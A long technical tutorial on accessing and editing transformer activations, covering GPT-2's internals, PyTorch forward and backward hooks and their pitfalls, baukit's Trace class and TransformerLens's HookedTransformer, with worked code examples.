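# Reading and changing neural network activations: hooks, graph tracing and tools for large models

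## What activations are and what researchers do with them

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. A language model, for example, turns text into a score for every possible next word through a long series of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, each of which produces an array of numbers called a tensor. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations are recomputed for every input, so anything the network has computed about a particular text must be in its activations.

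Interpretability research, which tries to explain how networks arrive at their outputs, has worked with activations for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work, which followed the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. The survey also describes how Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that early layers of an image network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. All of this research requires access to the activations, and how hard they are to get depends on the software that runs the network.

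### One sentence through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by today's standards and runs on a laptop, which is why so many tutorials use it. It has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each, uses vectors of 768 numbers, and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a reference page for the library many researchers use to load their models.

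For example, the tokenizer splits "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into ten tokens, three of them for "Eiffel". For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting 10 × 768 tensor holds the embeddings.

The embeddings then pass through the blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of the two adds its result to what was already there. If x is the tensor that enters a block and LN is a normalisation step that rescales each vector, the block computes

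x′ = x + Attention(LN(x))

output = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The paper treats it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. Its shape stays 10 × 768 from the first block to the last.

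Attention moves information between tokens. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a vector of 64 numbers. To score a pair of tokens, the head takes the dot product of one token's query with the other's key and divides by √64. It then turns each token's scores into weights that sum to one. These weights form the attention pattern, a 10 × 10 grid for each head that shows how much each token draws on the others and itself. GPT-2 blocks attention to later tokens, so nearly half of the grid is zero. The head uses the weights to average the value vectors, and another matrix maps the average back to 768 numbers.

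The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called GELU, and projects the result back to 768. The 3,072 intermediate values are the MLP activations, and researchers often call them neurons. After the twelfth block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives 50,257 scores, or logits, for each token position. The scores at the last position are used to predict the next token. For this sentence, " Paris" has the highest score.

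| Tensor | Shape for ten tokens | Total over the network |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 10 × 768 | 7,680 |
| Residual stream after a block | 10 × 768 | 92,160 |
| Attention pattern of a block | 12 × 10 × 10 | 14,400 |
| MLP activations of a block | 10 × 3,072 | 368,640 |
| Logits | 10 × 50,257 | 502,570 |

Attention patterns make up a larger share of the activations as the input gets longer, because their size grows with the square of its length. At 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 accepts, they come to about 151 million numbers, while the residual stream vectors from all 12 blocks come to about 9 million.

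### Reading, overwriting and taking gradients

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) observes that research on the internals of trained networks follows one common pattern, in which the researcher inserts experimental code between the steps of the network's computation. To work with activations, that code must be able to do three things.

A tool for working with activations has to read values, which means keeping a copy of a tensor after the forward pass has moved on. Some methods, such as the logit lens, need only this. The logit lens takes the residual stream h at a middle layer and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U to it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives the formula as softmax(W_U · LN(h)). The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining blocks added nothing. A known limit of reading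 is that a tensor can contain information that later layers don't use.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during a forward pass. The rest of the network computes with the new value, so any change in the output is an effect of the edit. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, sets the value vectors of one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, located in the first block, to zero. The model's loss (its average prediction error) on a 33-token text rises from 3.999 to 5.453. The size of the increase may be different for other texts or replacement values.

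The third operation is to take a gradient, the derivative of some output number, such as the logit for " Paris", with respect to every entry of an activation. The gradient has the same shape as the activation and shows how a small change to each entry would affect the output. Multiplying it by the size of a planned edit estimates the edit's effect without running it. One backward pass yields these estimates for every activation, whereas each real edit needs its own forward pass. The estimate is linear, so it can be badly wrong for large edits. Inseq's *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2* uses a related method, gradient times activation, to look for stored facts in the intermediate layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Gradients need extra memory because the framework must keep intermediate values until the backward pass has used them, so the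 TransformerLens notebook switches gradients off at the start.

### What the main methods need from a tool

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they can recover some property of the input from them. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that uses activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to predict whether a statement is true or false, with 94% accuracy on unambiguous statements. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version takes the dot product of each token's vector with a learned vector, averages the results over the tokens, and compares that score with a threshold. This adds little computation, since the model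 computes the activations anyway, and Google has put probes informed by this work into its deployed Gemini models. The team also found that probes trained on short texts failed to generalise to long ones. Training a probe requires reading activations at one layer over many inputs, and using it in deployment requires reading them during the live forward pass.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the same activation from another and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves activations such as the MLP outputs, then copies one of them into a run of the second prompt and measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the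 experiment finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark rather than those that handle things like English grammar.

The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising, which copies values from a clean run into a corrupted one to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, from noising, which copies values from a corrupted run into a clean one to test whether the values they replace are necessary. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone doesn't restore C, because B is still corrupted, so denoising misses A's role, while noising reveals it because corrupting A alone breaks C.

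The TransformerLens notebook runs a denoising experiment on a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, presumably John. The corrupted version makes John the giver. The logit for " John" minus the logit for " Mary" is 4.276 on the clean sentence and −2.738 on the corrupted one. The notebook then copies the residual stream from the clean run into the corrupted run at the start of each block, one position at a time, which takes about 200 forward passes. Up to the middle of the network, patching has an effect only at the position of the changed name. Heads in blocks 7 and 8 then move the information to the final token. Patching requires reading an activation in one run and overwriting the activation at exactly the same place in another, and both steps must be fast enough to repeat hundreds of times.

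Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation, usually the residual stream, to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it more or less likely to refuse a request. The vector may come from a probe. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used the directions probes identify for intervention as well as measurement. A language model generates one token per forward pass, so steering needs an overwrite that stays in place for the whole generation.

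A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. They hope that each learned direction, or feature, corresponds to one concept. Researchers disagree about how well this works. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks. Training an SAE requires reading many activations, and testing its features also requires overwriting activations.

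### A small task for comparing tools

One experiment on GPT-2 small uses both reading and overwriting, and is short enough to write in any tool. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", reads the output of block 6 and notes the predicted next token. The researcher then runs the sentence again with the output of block 0 set to zero, and checks how the prediction changes. (Programmers count from zero, so block 0 is the first of the twelve.) The documentation of the Python package nnsight has nearly the same example and gives the shape of the block 6 output as 1 × 10 × 768, where the 1 is the number of texts in the batch. That example edits and reads in a single pass, so the edit has already changed the value it reads from block 6.

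In vLLM, an engine for serving models to many users, the GPT-2 code shows that a block returns the whole residual stream, not just what the block added to it. Zeroing the output of block 0 therefore erases the embeddings as well, and all ten positions continue with the same vector of zeros. They stay identical through the later layers because the MLP gives equal outputs for equal inputs, an average of identical value vectors is the same whatever the attention weights, and GPT-2 adds position information only at the start. Up to rounding, the logits are the same at all ten positions and would be the same for any other prompt, so comparing them is a handy way to check whether a tool has really applied the edit.

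It also means that the result is not evidence of what block 0 in particular contributes. To test that, one would zero the block's attention and MLP outputs separately and leave the embeddings alone. Zero would still be an arbitrary choice. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it has no special meaning in the network, and they consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled. The choice can change the conclusion. In the LessWrong post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, zeroing head 3 of one layer cut the activity of an SAE feature by 57%, against 12% for head 6, but replacing the outputs with their means made a different head appear most important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results are similarly sensitive to how researchers corrupt the input and how they measure the output.

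### Why access is a matter of software design

Anyone who has the weights can in principle get all these numbers, but most of them disappear within milliseconds. vLLM's GPT-2 block keeps its working tensor in a variable called `hidden_states`, which it reassigns four times in a single pass. Once nothing refers to an old tensor, the framework frees its memory. The 3,072 MLP activations are discarded even sooner. Modular's *Feed-forward network (MLP)*, part of a tutorial on building GPT-2, explains that this dimension exists only inside the MLP and that the rest of the block uses vectors of 768.

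Other values never exist as tensors. Fast attention routines compute the attention pattern in small pieces and discard each piece after use, so *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a library that gives different models a common interface, has to switch the model to a slower attention implementation before users can read the pattern. Efficient code also never computes the separate contribution of each attention head, which researchers would like to see. It stacks the results of all heads and multiplies once by a large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show gives the same answer as multiplying each head's result by its own matrix and adding up the products. They expected such cases to be common, because the fastest of many equivalent ways to write a computation will probably not be the most interpretable.

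A program can refer only to the places in a model that the model's developers named. These are mostly modules, which are building blocks such as an attention layer or an MLP. Hugging Face's GPT-2 has options to return the residual stream after each block and the attention patterns, but not the MLP activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this limitation to the fact that developers usually optimise standard machine learning software for training models, not for analysing trained ones. Researchers get around it by using hooks, which are functions that the framework calls when it computes a given module, or by rewriting the model so that every step has a name.

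Tools for this work differ in how they trade off access to a model's tensors against speed and memory use. TransformerLens puts an access point around every activation in the model, but according to its notebook, storing them all can take a prohibitive amount of memory with larger models or longer texts. The notebook includes an example that keeps only one attention pattern and stops the forward pass after the first block.

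The resources required probably also affect which models people study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, although much stronger open models were available. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. They suspect that engineering barriers explain the choice, but small models are also easier to understand. The Eiffel Tower task is easy to implement because block outputs are small and nearly every implementation names the blocks. It would be harder with one head's contribution to the residual stream in place of block 6's output, because standard GPT-2 code doesn't compute that contribution as a separate tensor.

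## How hooks work on PyTorch's nested modules

Most models and tools in this field are built on PyTorch. Every PyTorch model is an object of the class `nn.Module`, and so is nearly every named part of it, down to single matrix multiplications. A hook attaches to one of these objects. The activations a researcher can reach with hooks therefore depend on how the developers divided the model into modules and whether the model runs each module in the ordinary way.

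### The module tree

A module holds parameters and does its computation in a method called `forward`. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) builds a small example, `Net`, which creates two linear layers and assigns them to `self.l0` and `self.l1`. `nn.Module` overrides Python's normal attribute assignment to check the type of each value, and if the value is a module, stores it in an internal dictionary of submodules. Submodules can have their own submodules, so the dictionaries form a tree. A plain Python list isn't a module, so layers kept in one are left out of the tree. PyTorch provides `ModuleList` for these layers, which names each one by its position in the list.

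The method `named_modules()` walks the tree and returns every module with its path from the root, joined by dots. If `BigNet` contains `Net` under the attribute `net`, the full name of the first linear layer in `Net` is `net.l0`. In Hugging Face's GPT-2, the blocks are in a `ModuleList` named `h`, and some of the names are:

| Name | Output for each token |
|---|---|
| `transformer.wte` | Token embedding (768 numbers) |
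| `transformer.h.6` | Residual stream after block 6 (768) |
| `transformer.h.6.attn.c_attn` | Queries, keys and values of all heads, side by side (2,304) |
| `transformer.h.6.attn` | What the attention layer adds to the stream (768) |
| `transformer.h.6.mlp.act` | MLP activations (3,072) |
| `transformer.h.6.mlp` | What the MLP adds to the stream (768) |
| `lm_head` | Logits (50,257) |

Only the code in `forward` determines which modules run and in what order. The module tree does not contain this information.

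### What happens when a program calls a module

Developers write `forward`, but users run a module by calling it like a function, as in `model(x)`. Python then executes the object's `__call__` method, which runs `forward` and any hooks. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
def __call__(self, *args):
    for hook in self.pre_hooks:
        new = hook(self, args)
        if new is not None:
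            args = new if isinstance(new, tuple) else (new,)
    output = self.forward(*args)
    for hook in self.forward_hooks:
        new = hook(self, args, output)
        if new is not None:
            output = new
    return output
```

The real method, in PyTorch's source code, first checks whether any hooks exist and goes straight to `forward` if there are none.

Calling `model.forward(x)` directly skips every hook on `model`, because `forward` contains no code to run them. Hooks on submodules still run as long as `forward` calls the submodules normally, for example with `self.l0(x)`. This can be confusing, because only the outer module's hooks fail to run and PyTorch gives no error or warning.

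The test for `None` also leads to two kinds of mistake. If a hook computes a new tensor but doesn't return it, the output stays the same, and if a hook meant only to read the output returns a value, that value replaces the output. For instance, the hook `lambda m, args, out: out.detach()` passes on the right numbers but cuts the connection that PyTorch needs to compute gradients for earlier layers.

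Hooks on the same module run in registration order, except that a hook registered with `prepend=True` runs first. Each hook receives the value as the previous one left it, so a hook that records the output captures an edit only if it runs after the hook that makes the edit.

### Types of hook

| Type | Method | Receives | May return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pre-hook | `register_forward_pre_hook` | Module, inputs | New inputs |
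| Forward hook | `register_forward_hook` | Module, inputs, output | New output |
| Full backward pre-hook | `register_full_backward_pre_hook` | Module, gradients for the outputs | New gradients for the outputs |
| Full backward hook | `register_full_backward_hook` | Module, gradients for the inputs and the outputs | New gradients for the inputs |
| Tensor hook | `register_hook`, on a tensor | Gradient for that tensor | New gradient |

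By default, forward hooks and pre-hooks receive a module's positional arguments but not its keyword arguments. If a model calls its attention layer as `attn(hidden_states=x)`, a pre-hook on that layer gets an empty tuple. Registering a hook with `with_kwargs=True` also passes it the keyword arguments, and a pre-hook that changes anything must then return both the positional and keyword arguments. Forward hooks registered with `always_call=True` run even if the module raises an error.

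Backward hooks run while PyTorch computes gradients. During the forward pass, PyTorch records each operation as a node in a graph, and the backward pass goes through this graph in reverse. A module may contain many nodes, so PyTorch needs to mark its start and end. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, explains that PyTorch passes all the module's input tensors through one extra operation that returns them unchanged, and does the same with the outputs. Each operation adds a single node where PyTorch can collect the gradients. In the source code, the step for the outputs comes after the forward hooks, although the post lists it before them. A full backward hook therefore receives the gradient for the module's final output, including any changes the forward hooks made to that output.

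PyTorch has deprecated an older method, `register_backward_hook`, because it often gives the wrong quantities. It attaches to the module's last operation rather than to the whole module. According to the forum post, this works for a convolution, which is a single operation, but not for a linear layer. *Model hooks*, part of the documentation for the deep learning library fastai, uses the old method on a layer that turns 5 numbers into 3, with a batch of four inputs. The gradient for the inputs would be a 4 × 5 array, but the hook prints a vector of three numbers, a `None` and a 5 × 3 array. The three numbers are the column sums of the output gradient, so they are the gradient for the layer's bias. The array has the shape of the transposed weights.

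A tensor hook is attached to one tensor, not to a module. Each forward pass creates a new tensor, so the program has to register the hook again every time, usually from inside a forward hook. *Recent autograd hooks improvements* reports a fix for a bug that silently gave incorrect results when a program registered a hook on a tensor, modified the tensor in place and then registered another hook.

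Every type of module hook also has a global version, which applies to all modules in the program and runs before a module's own hooks. PyTorch's documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* recommends the global forward hook only for debugging and profiling, because it also affects any other model in the same program.

### The Eiffel Tower task with hooks

The task needs one forward hook that reads the output of block 6 and another that zeroes the output of block 0.

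```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2").eval()
ids = tok("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", return_tensors="pt")
saved = {}

def predict():
    with torch.no_grad():
        return tok.decode(model(**ids).logits[0, -1].argmax())

def read(module, args, output):
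    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["block 6"] = h.detach().clone()

def zeroed(output):
    if isinstance(output, tuple):
        return (torch.zeros_like(output[0]),) + output[1:]
    return torch.zeros_like(output)

handle = model.transformer.h[6].register_forward_hook(read)
try:
    print(predict())
finally:
    handle.remove()

handle = model.transformer.h[0].register_forward_hook(
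    lambda module, args, output: zeroed(output))
try:
    print(predict())
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

The first run predicts " Paris" and stores a 1 × 10 × 768 tensor in `saved`. `read` returns nothing, so the model continues with the original value. In the second run, block 1 receives zeros. Registering a hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` in the `finally` clause removes the hook even if the run fails.

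Gradients need a small change. To find out how the logit for " Paris" depends on the output of block 6, a forward hook can attach a tensor hook to that output:

```python
grads = {}
paris = tok.encode(" Paris")[0]

def watch(module, args, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    h.register_hook(lambda g: grads.update(block6=g))

handle = model.transformer.h[6].register_forward_hook(watch)
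try:
    model(**ids).logits[0, -1, paris].backward()
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

This run doesn't use `predict`, because `torch.no_grad()` would stop PyTorch from recording the operations that it needs for the backward pass.

### Values that no hook can reach

Hooks give access to the inputs and outputs of modules. Values that `forward` computes between module calls are ordinary Python variables, and hooks receive them only if the model passes them to another module. The example network `Net` applies `F.relu` between its two linear layers. You can't attach a hook to `F.relu` because it is a function, not a module, but a pre-hook on the second layer receives its output.

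A pre-hook is less reliable for editing a variable than for reading it. Halfway through a GPT-2 block, after attention and before the MLP, the residual stream exists only as a variable. The block passes this tensor to the normalisation layer `ln_2` and later adds the MLP's result to it. A pre-hook on `ln_2` can read the stream there. If the pre-hook returns a different tensor, only the MLP gets the new value, and the block still adds the MLP's result to the old one. Overwriting the tensor's contents in place takes almost the same code, but it changes both the MLP's input and the value the block adds the result to, so it is a different experiment.

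Hooks can't reach attention patterns while the model uses a fast attention routine. The Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability*, a guide to the Harvard institute's training software, suggests rewriting the attention layer or switching to a slower implementation. In Hugging Face's GPT-2, the slower implementation happens to make the pattern accessible because it passes the pattern through a dropout module, `attn_dropout`. This module does nothing outside training, so a hook on it can read or replace the pattern. The faster implementation never calls the module, so the hook never runs. TransformerLens adds modules for this purpose, placing a do-nothing module called a HookPoint at each value of interest.

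PyTorch's attention layer, `nn.MultiheadAttention`, never calls its output projection submodule, `out_proj`, so forward hooks on that submodule don't run. In the forum thread *Pytorch Transformer doesn't work with register_forward_pre_hook*, a user put the same hook on `out_proj` and another linear layer, and only the hook on the other layer printed anything. A reply explained that the model uses `out_proj`'s parameters but never calls the module. In a copy of the class that a user adapted and posted in *Using hook to get the gradient of attention map in nn.MultiheadAttention*, the layer passes `self.out_proj.weight` and `self.out_proj.bias` to a function that does the multiplication itself. The optimised path for inference also uses the two tensors without calling the module.

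A hook on the whole attention layer still gets the result of the projection, but no module hook can get the input to `out_proj`, which contains the separate results of the heads. According to PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention*, the layer returns a tuple of the attention output, which is the result of the projection, and the attention weights. The layer averages the weights over the heads by default, and returns `None` in their place if the caller sets `need_weights=False`. A pre-hook with `with_kwargs=True` can change both settings before the layer runs.

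Hugging Face's GPT-2 doesn't have this problem because it calls its output projection, `attn.c_proj`, as a module. A pre-hook there receives the results of all 12 heads side by side, 64 numbers for each. The hook can switch off head 3 by setting columns 192 to 255 to zero.

The user in the first thread also asked for a systematic way to find modules that never run. The person who replied knew of no method apart from attaching hooks and looking at what they print. A global hook can do this for the whole model at once:

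```python
from torch.nn.modules.module import register_module_forward_hook

called = set()
handle = register_module_forward_hook(
    lambda module, args, output: called.add(module))
try:
    predict()
finally:
    handle.remove()
print([n for n, m in model.named_modules() if m not in called])
```

The list will include `transformer.h`, which is harmless because a `ModuleList` is a container with no computation of its own. A hook on any other module in the list would do nothing for this input.

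### Hooks that run but give the wrong value

Many modules return a tuple. Hugging Face's blocks return a tuple in some models and library versions and a bare tensor in others, so the code above checks the format. A hook written for one format can fail on the other without raising an error. If the output is a bare tensor, `output[0]` selects the first text in the batch instead of the first item of a tuple, and an edit such as `output[0][:] = 0` zeroes only that text. The result is still correct with a batch of one, so the mistake appears only with larger batches. The Kempner Institute's software handles tuples but stores nothing if a module returns a dictionary or a more complicated structure, so its guide recommends checking after the first run that every layer has a value.

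In-place operations overwrite a tensor instead of creating a new one, so they can change a value after a hook has saved it. Bhaskhar's *Intermediate Activations* (2020), a tutorial on hooks, saves activations from the image network ResNet-18 with `output.detach()`, which removes the gradient history but leaves the saved tensor sharing memory with the original. This does no harm for the three layers in the tutorial, but it would for the network's first normalisation layer, `bn1`. The next step after `bn1` is a ReLU with `inplace=True`, which overwrites negative numbers with zeros. Someone who saved the output of `bn1` this way would find no negative values in it and might draw conclusions about the wrong layer. Adding `.clone()` avoids this by copying the tensor. Moving the tensor to the CPU also copies it if the model runs on a GPU, but not if the tensor is already on the CPU.

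If a module has a full backward hook, PyTorch raises an error when the model modifies that module's inputs or outputs in place, so a full backward hook on `bn1` would stop the run. For forward hooks, the documentation warns that changing a module's input in place has no effect on `forward`, which has already finished. Other parts of the model may still use that tensor, however. In GPT-2, the input of a block's first normalisation layer is the residual stream, so a forward hook that overwrites this input changes the tensor to which the block adds its attention output.

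A module can also run more than once in one forward pass. Each basic block of ResNet-18, for example, uses its one ReLU module twice. A hook that saves the module's output under the module's name will keep only the second result, and a hook that edits the output will change it both times. Appending each output to a list keeps them all, and a counter can limit an edit to one of the calls. Hooks also run repeatedly during text generation, because the model runs once for each new token. With Hugging Face's default settings, a hook on a GPT-2 block receives all ten tokens of the Eiffel Tower prompt in the first run and only the newest token in each later run, because the model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens. A hook that edits "position 4" will therefore work in the first run and fail in the second.

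Activation checkpointing saves memory during training by discarding most activations after the forward pass and computing them again when the backward pass needs them. The recomputation also goes through `__call__`, so hooks inside the checkpointed part run again, and a list of saved values may contain everything twice. Hooks that edit activations carry a greater risk. If a researcher zeroes an MLP output, removes the hook after the forward pass and then computes gradients, the recomputation runs without the edit, and the gradients no longer match the output the researcher measured. An editing hook therefore has to stay in place until the backward pass has finished.

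### Memory and forgotten hooks

A hook that saves an activation also keeps its memory in use. If the hook saves the output without `detach()`, the tensor stays linked to the graph of operations that produced it, which also keeps the intermediate values that PyTorch stored for the backward pass in memory. A small saved tensor can therefore keep far more memory in use than its own size. Saving a slice such as `output[:, -1]`, which selects the last token, keeps the full tensor in memory because the slice is a view into it. The program can free that memory by copying the slice and dropping the original.

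The Kempner Institute's guide calculates the size of the layer outputs for a model with 7 billion parameters. One layer's output for 16 texts of 4,096 tokens takes 1 GB, with 4,096 numbers per token and 4 bytes per number. The guide puts the total for 32 layers and about 2,000 texts at 256 GB, but this is too low. There are 128 batches of 16 texts, so the total is 128 × 32 × 1 GB, or about 4 TB. The larger total strengthens the case for the guide's advice to start with three to five layers. The guide also suggests allowing for about 1.5 times the usual running time.

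Hooks stay on a module until the program removes them. A forgotten hook that reads activations slows down every later run and keeps filling memory, while one that edits them changes every later result. Duplicate hooks are easy to create in notebooks, because running a cell twice registers its hook twice. The second copy makes no difference if the hook sets a tensor to zero, but a steering hook would add its vector twice, making its effect look stronger in the experiment. Errors in the middle of a run also commonly leave hooks in place, because the program may never reach the line that removes them.

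Python has a standard solution for this kind of problem, the context manager. Code inside a `with` block runs between a setup step and a cleanup step, and Python performs the cleanup even after an error. The fastai documentation gives this as the reason why its `Hook` class works as a context manager. In interpretability research, a well-known version is baukit, a small library by David Bau. Its `Trace` class takes a model and a dotted name:

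```python
from baukit import Trace

with Trace(model, "transformer.h.6") as t:
    print(predict())
block6 = t.output

with Trace(model, "transformer.h.0", edit_output=zeroed):
    print(predict())
```

`Trace` looks up the module, registers one forward hook and removes it at the end of the block. The hook applies the `edit_output` function, if there is one, before saving the result, so `t.output` contains the value after the edit. The options `clone` and `detach` are off by default, so the warnings about memory and in-place operations still apply. With `stop=True`, the hook ends the forward pass early by raising a special error as soon as it has the value, and `Trace` catches the error. A second class, `TraceDict`, does the same for several modules at once. baukit makes hooks shorter and safer, but it can only reach what an ordinary forward hook can.

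### Alternatives to hooks

Bhaskhar's tutorial compares hooks with two older approaches. One is to take the list of the model's submodules, drop those after the layer of interest and chain the rest with `nn.Sequential`, which feeds each module's output into the next. This works for simple networks and avoids running the later layers. But it reaches only the top-level submodules and skips everything `forward` does between them. ResNet-18's `forward` calls a function to flatten the tensor just before the last layer, so a chain of all its submodules would fail at that layer. A chain of GPT-2's submodules would fail sooner, because GPT-2 adds its token and position embeddings together, whereas `nn.Sequential` would try to feed one into the other.

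The other approach is to edit the model's code so that `forward` also returns the values of interest. This gives access to any value the model computes, including attention patterns and values from the middle of a block. Bhaskhar calls it the most common method among student researchers, but points out that they then have to understand someone else's code and maintain their own copy of it.

Copies can also be wrong. The user who posted the adapted `nn.MultiheadAttention` wanted the gradient of the attention pattern, so they rewrote PyTorch's attention function in Python and added a tensor hook on the pattern. They then found that the model's outputs had changed, which an error in the posted code explains. Its formula for the scores gives different letters to the dimension that queries and keys should share, so it sums each query and each key separately and multiplies the two sums instead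 of taking a dot product. The function uses the same formula to combine the pattern with the value vectors, which gives every token the plain sum of all the values, whatever the pattern is. A hook would have left the original computation unchanged, but no hook could have reached the pattern inside PyTorch's function.

Some models can return activations themselves. In Hugging Face's library, `output_hidden_states=True` adds the residual stream to the model's output, and `model(**ids, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states[7]` is enough for the reading half of the Eiffel Tower task. The index is 7 because the first entry contains the embeddings, which makes 13 entries for GPT-2's 12 blocks. The option can't do the other half, because the forward pass is over by the time the program receives the values. It also keeps all 13 tensors even if the researcher wants just one. GPT-2 applies its final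 normalisation before saving the last entry, so a logit lens that normalises every entry would normalise that one twice, and its prediction there might not match the model's actual output.

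## Giving the same access points to different architectures

The hook code for the Eiffel Tower task uses the path `transformer.h`, so it runs on GPT-2 but stops with an error on Llama, Meta's family of open models, where the list of blocks is called `model.layers`. A wrong path is easy to fix, but other differences between architectures are harder to notice because code written for one model can run on another and return a different quantity.

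### The same quantity in two models

| Quantity in block 6 | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the block | Output of `transformer.h.6` | Output of `model.layers.6` |
| What attention adds to the stream | Output of `transformer.h.6.attn` | Output of `model.layers.6.self_attn` |
| Queries | First third of the output of `transformer.h.6.attn.c_attn` | Output of `model.layers.6.self_attn.q_proj`, then rotated |
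| MLP activations | Output of `transformer.h.6.mlp.act` | Input of `model.layers.6.mlp.down_proj` |
| Stream between attention and MLP | Variable in the block's code | Variable in the block's code |

The MLP row is easy to get wrong. Llama's MLP makes two projections of its input, applies a nonlinear function to one of them and multiplies the two together. The output of its `act_fn` module is only one of the two factors, so `act_fn` is not the counterpart of GPT-2's `act`, despite the similar name. Using it by mistake raises no error because its output has the right shape.

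Queries differ too, because Llama rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation happens in an ordinary function after `q_proj`, so a hook on `q_proj` gets the queries before they are rotated. Many Llama models also have fewer key and value heads than query heads, so code that splits a tensor into three equal parts for queries, keys and values won't work on them.

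The format of an output can even change between versions of one library. Dumas reports that from version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the blocks of Llama and Qwen models return a bare tensor instead of a tuple. Code written for the old format then made the `output[0]` mistake described in the previous section, which caused silent errors in many interpretability experiments.

### HookedTransformer

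Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, where an internal tool called Garcon already provided named "probe points" inside models. The original library's main class, `HookedTransformer`, replaces each model's own code with a single transformer implementation that has options for the features that differ between model families. It then loads the weights of each supported model into this implementation.

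The access points are modules of the class `HookPoint`. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* defines a HookPoint as an `nn.Identity` module, which returns its input unchanged, at a named position in the model. Reduced to one head, an attention layer with hook points looks roughly like this:

```python
class Attention(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        q = self.hook_q(self.queries(x))
        k = self.hook_k(self.keys(x))
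        v = self.hook_v(self.values(x))
        scores = mask(q @ k.T / 8)
        pattern = self.hook_pattern(scores.softmax(-1))
        z = self.hook_z(pattern @ v)
        return self.project(z)
```

Each `hook_` line calls a module, so ordinary PyTorch hooks work there. The layer continues with whatever the call returns, so an edit reaches every later use of the value. In the previous section, a pre-hook on GPT-2's `ln_2` could replace the halfway residual stream for the MLP but not for the addition that follows. `HookedTransformer` fixes this by passing the halfway stream through `hook_resid_mid` before either use.

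`HookedTransformer` converts each model's weights to its own layout. Hugging Face stores GPT-2's query, key and value weights for a block as one 768 × 2,304 matrix. `HookedTransformer` splits it into three tensors of shape 12 × 768 × 64, with a separate dimension for the heads, so `hook_q` returns a 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 tensor for the Eiffel Tower sentence and `value[:, :, 3]` selects head 3. An option called `use_attn_result` also computes each head's separate contribution to the residual stream. It is off by default because its output is large. For 1,024 tokens, the contributions of all 144 heads come to about 113 million numbers, or 450 MB at four bytes each.

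Two methods cover most uses. `run_with_cache` returns the logits and a dictionary of activations, keyed by the names of the hook points. `run_with_hooks` takes pairs of a name and a function, runs the model once with those hooks and then removes them. The Eiffel Tower task becomes:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
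prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"

def zero(value, hook):
    return torch.zeros_like(value)

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(
    prompt, names_filter="blocks.6.hook_resid_post",
    prepend_bos=False)
block6 = cache["blocks.6.hook_resid_post"]
print(model.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax()))

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.hook_resid_post", zero)],
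    prepend_bos=False)
print(model.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax()))
```

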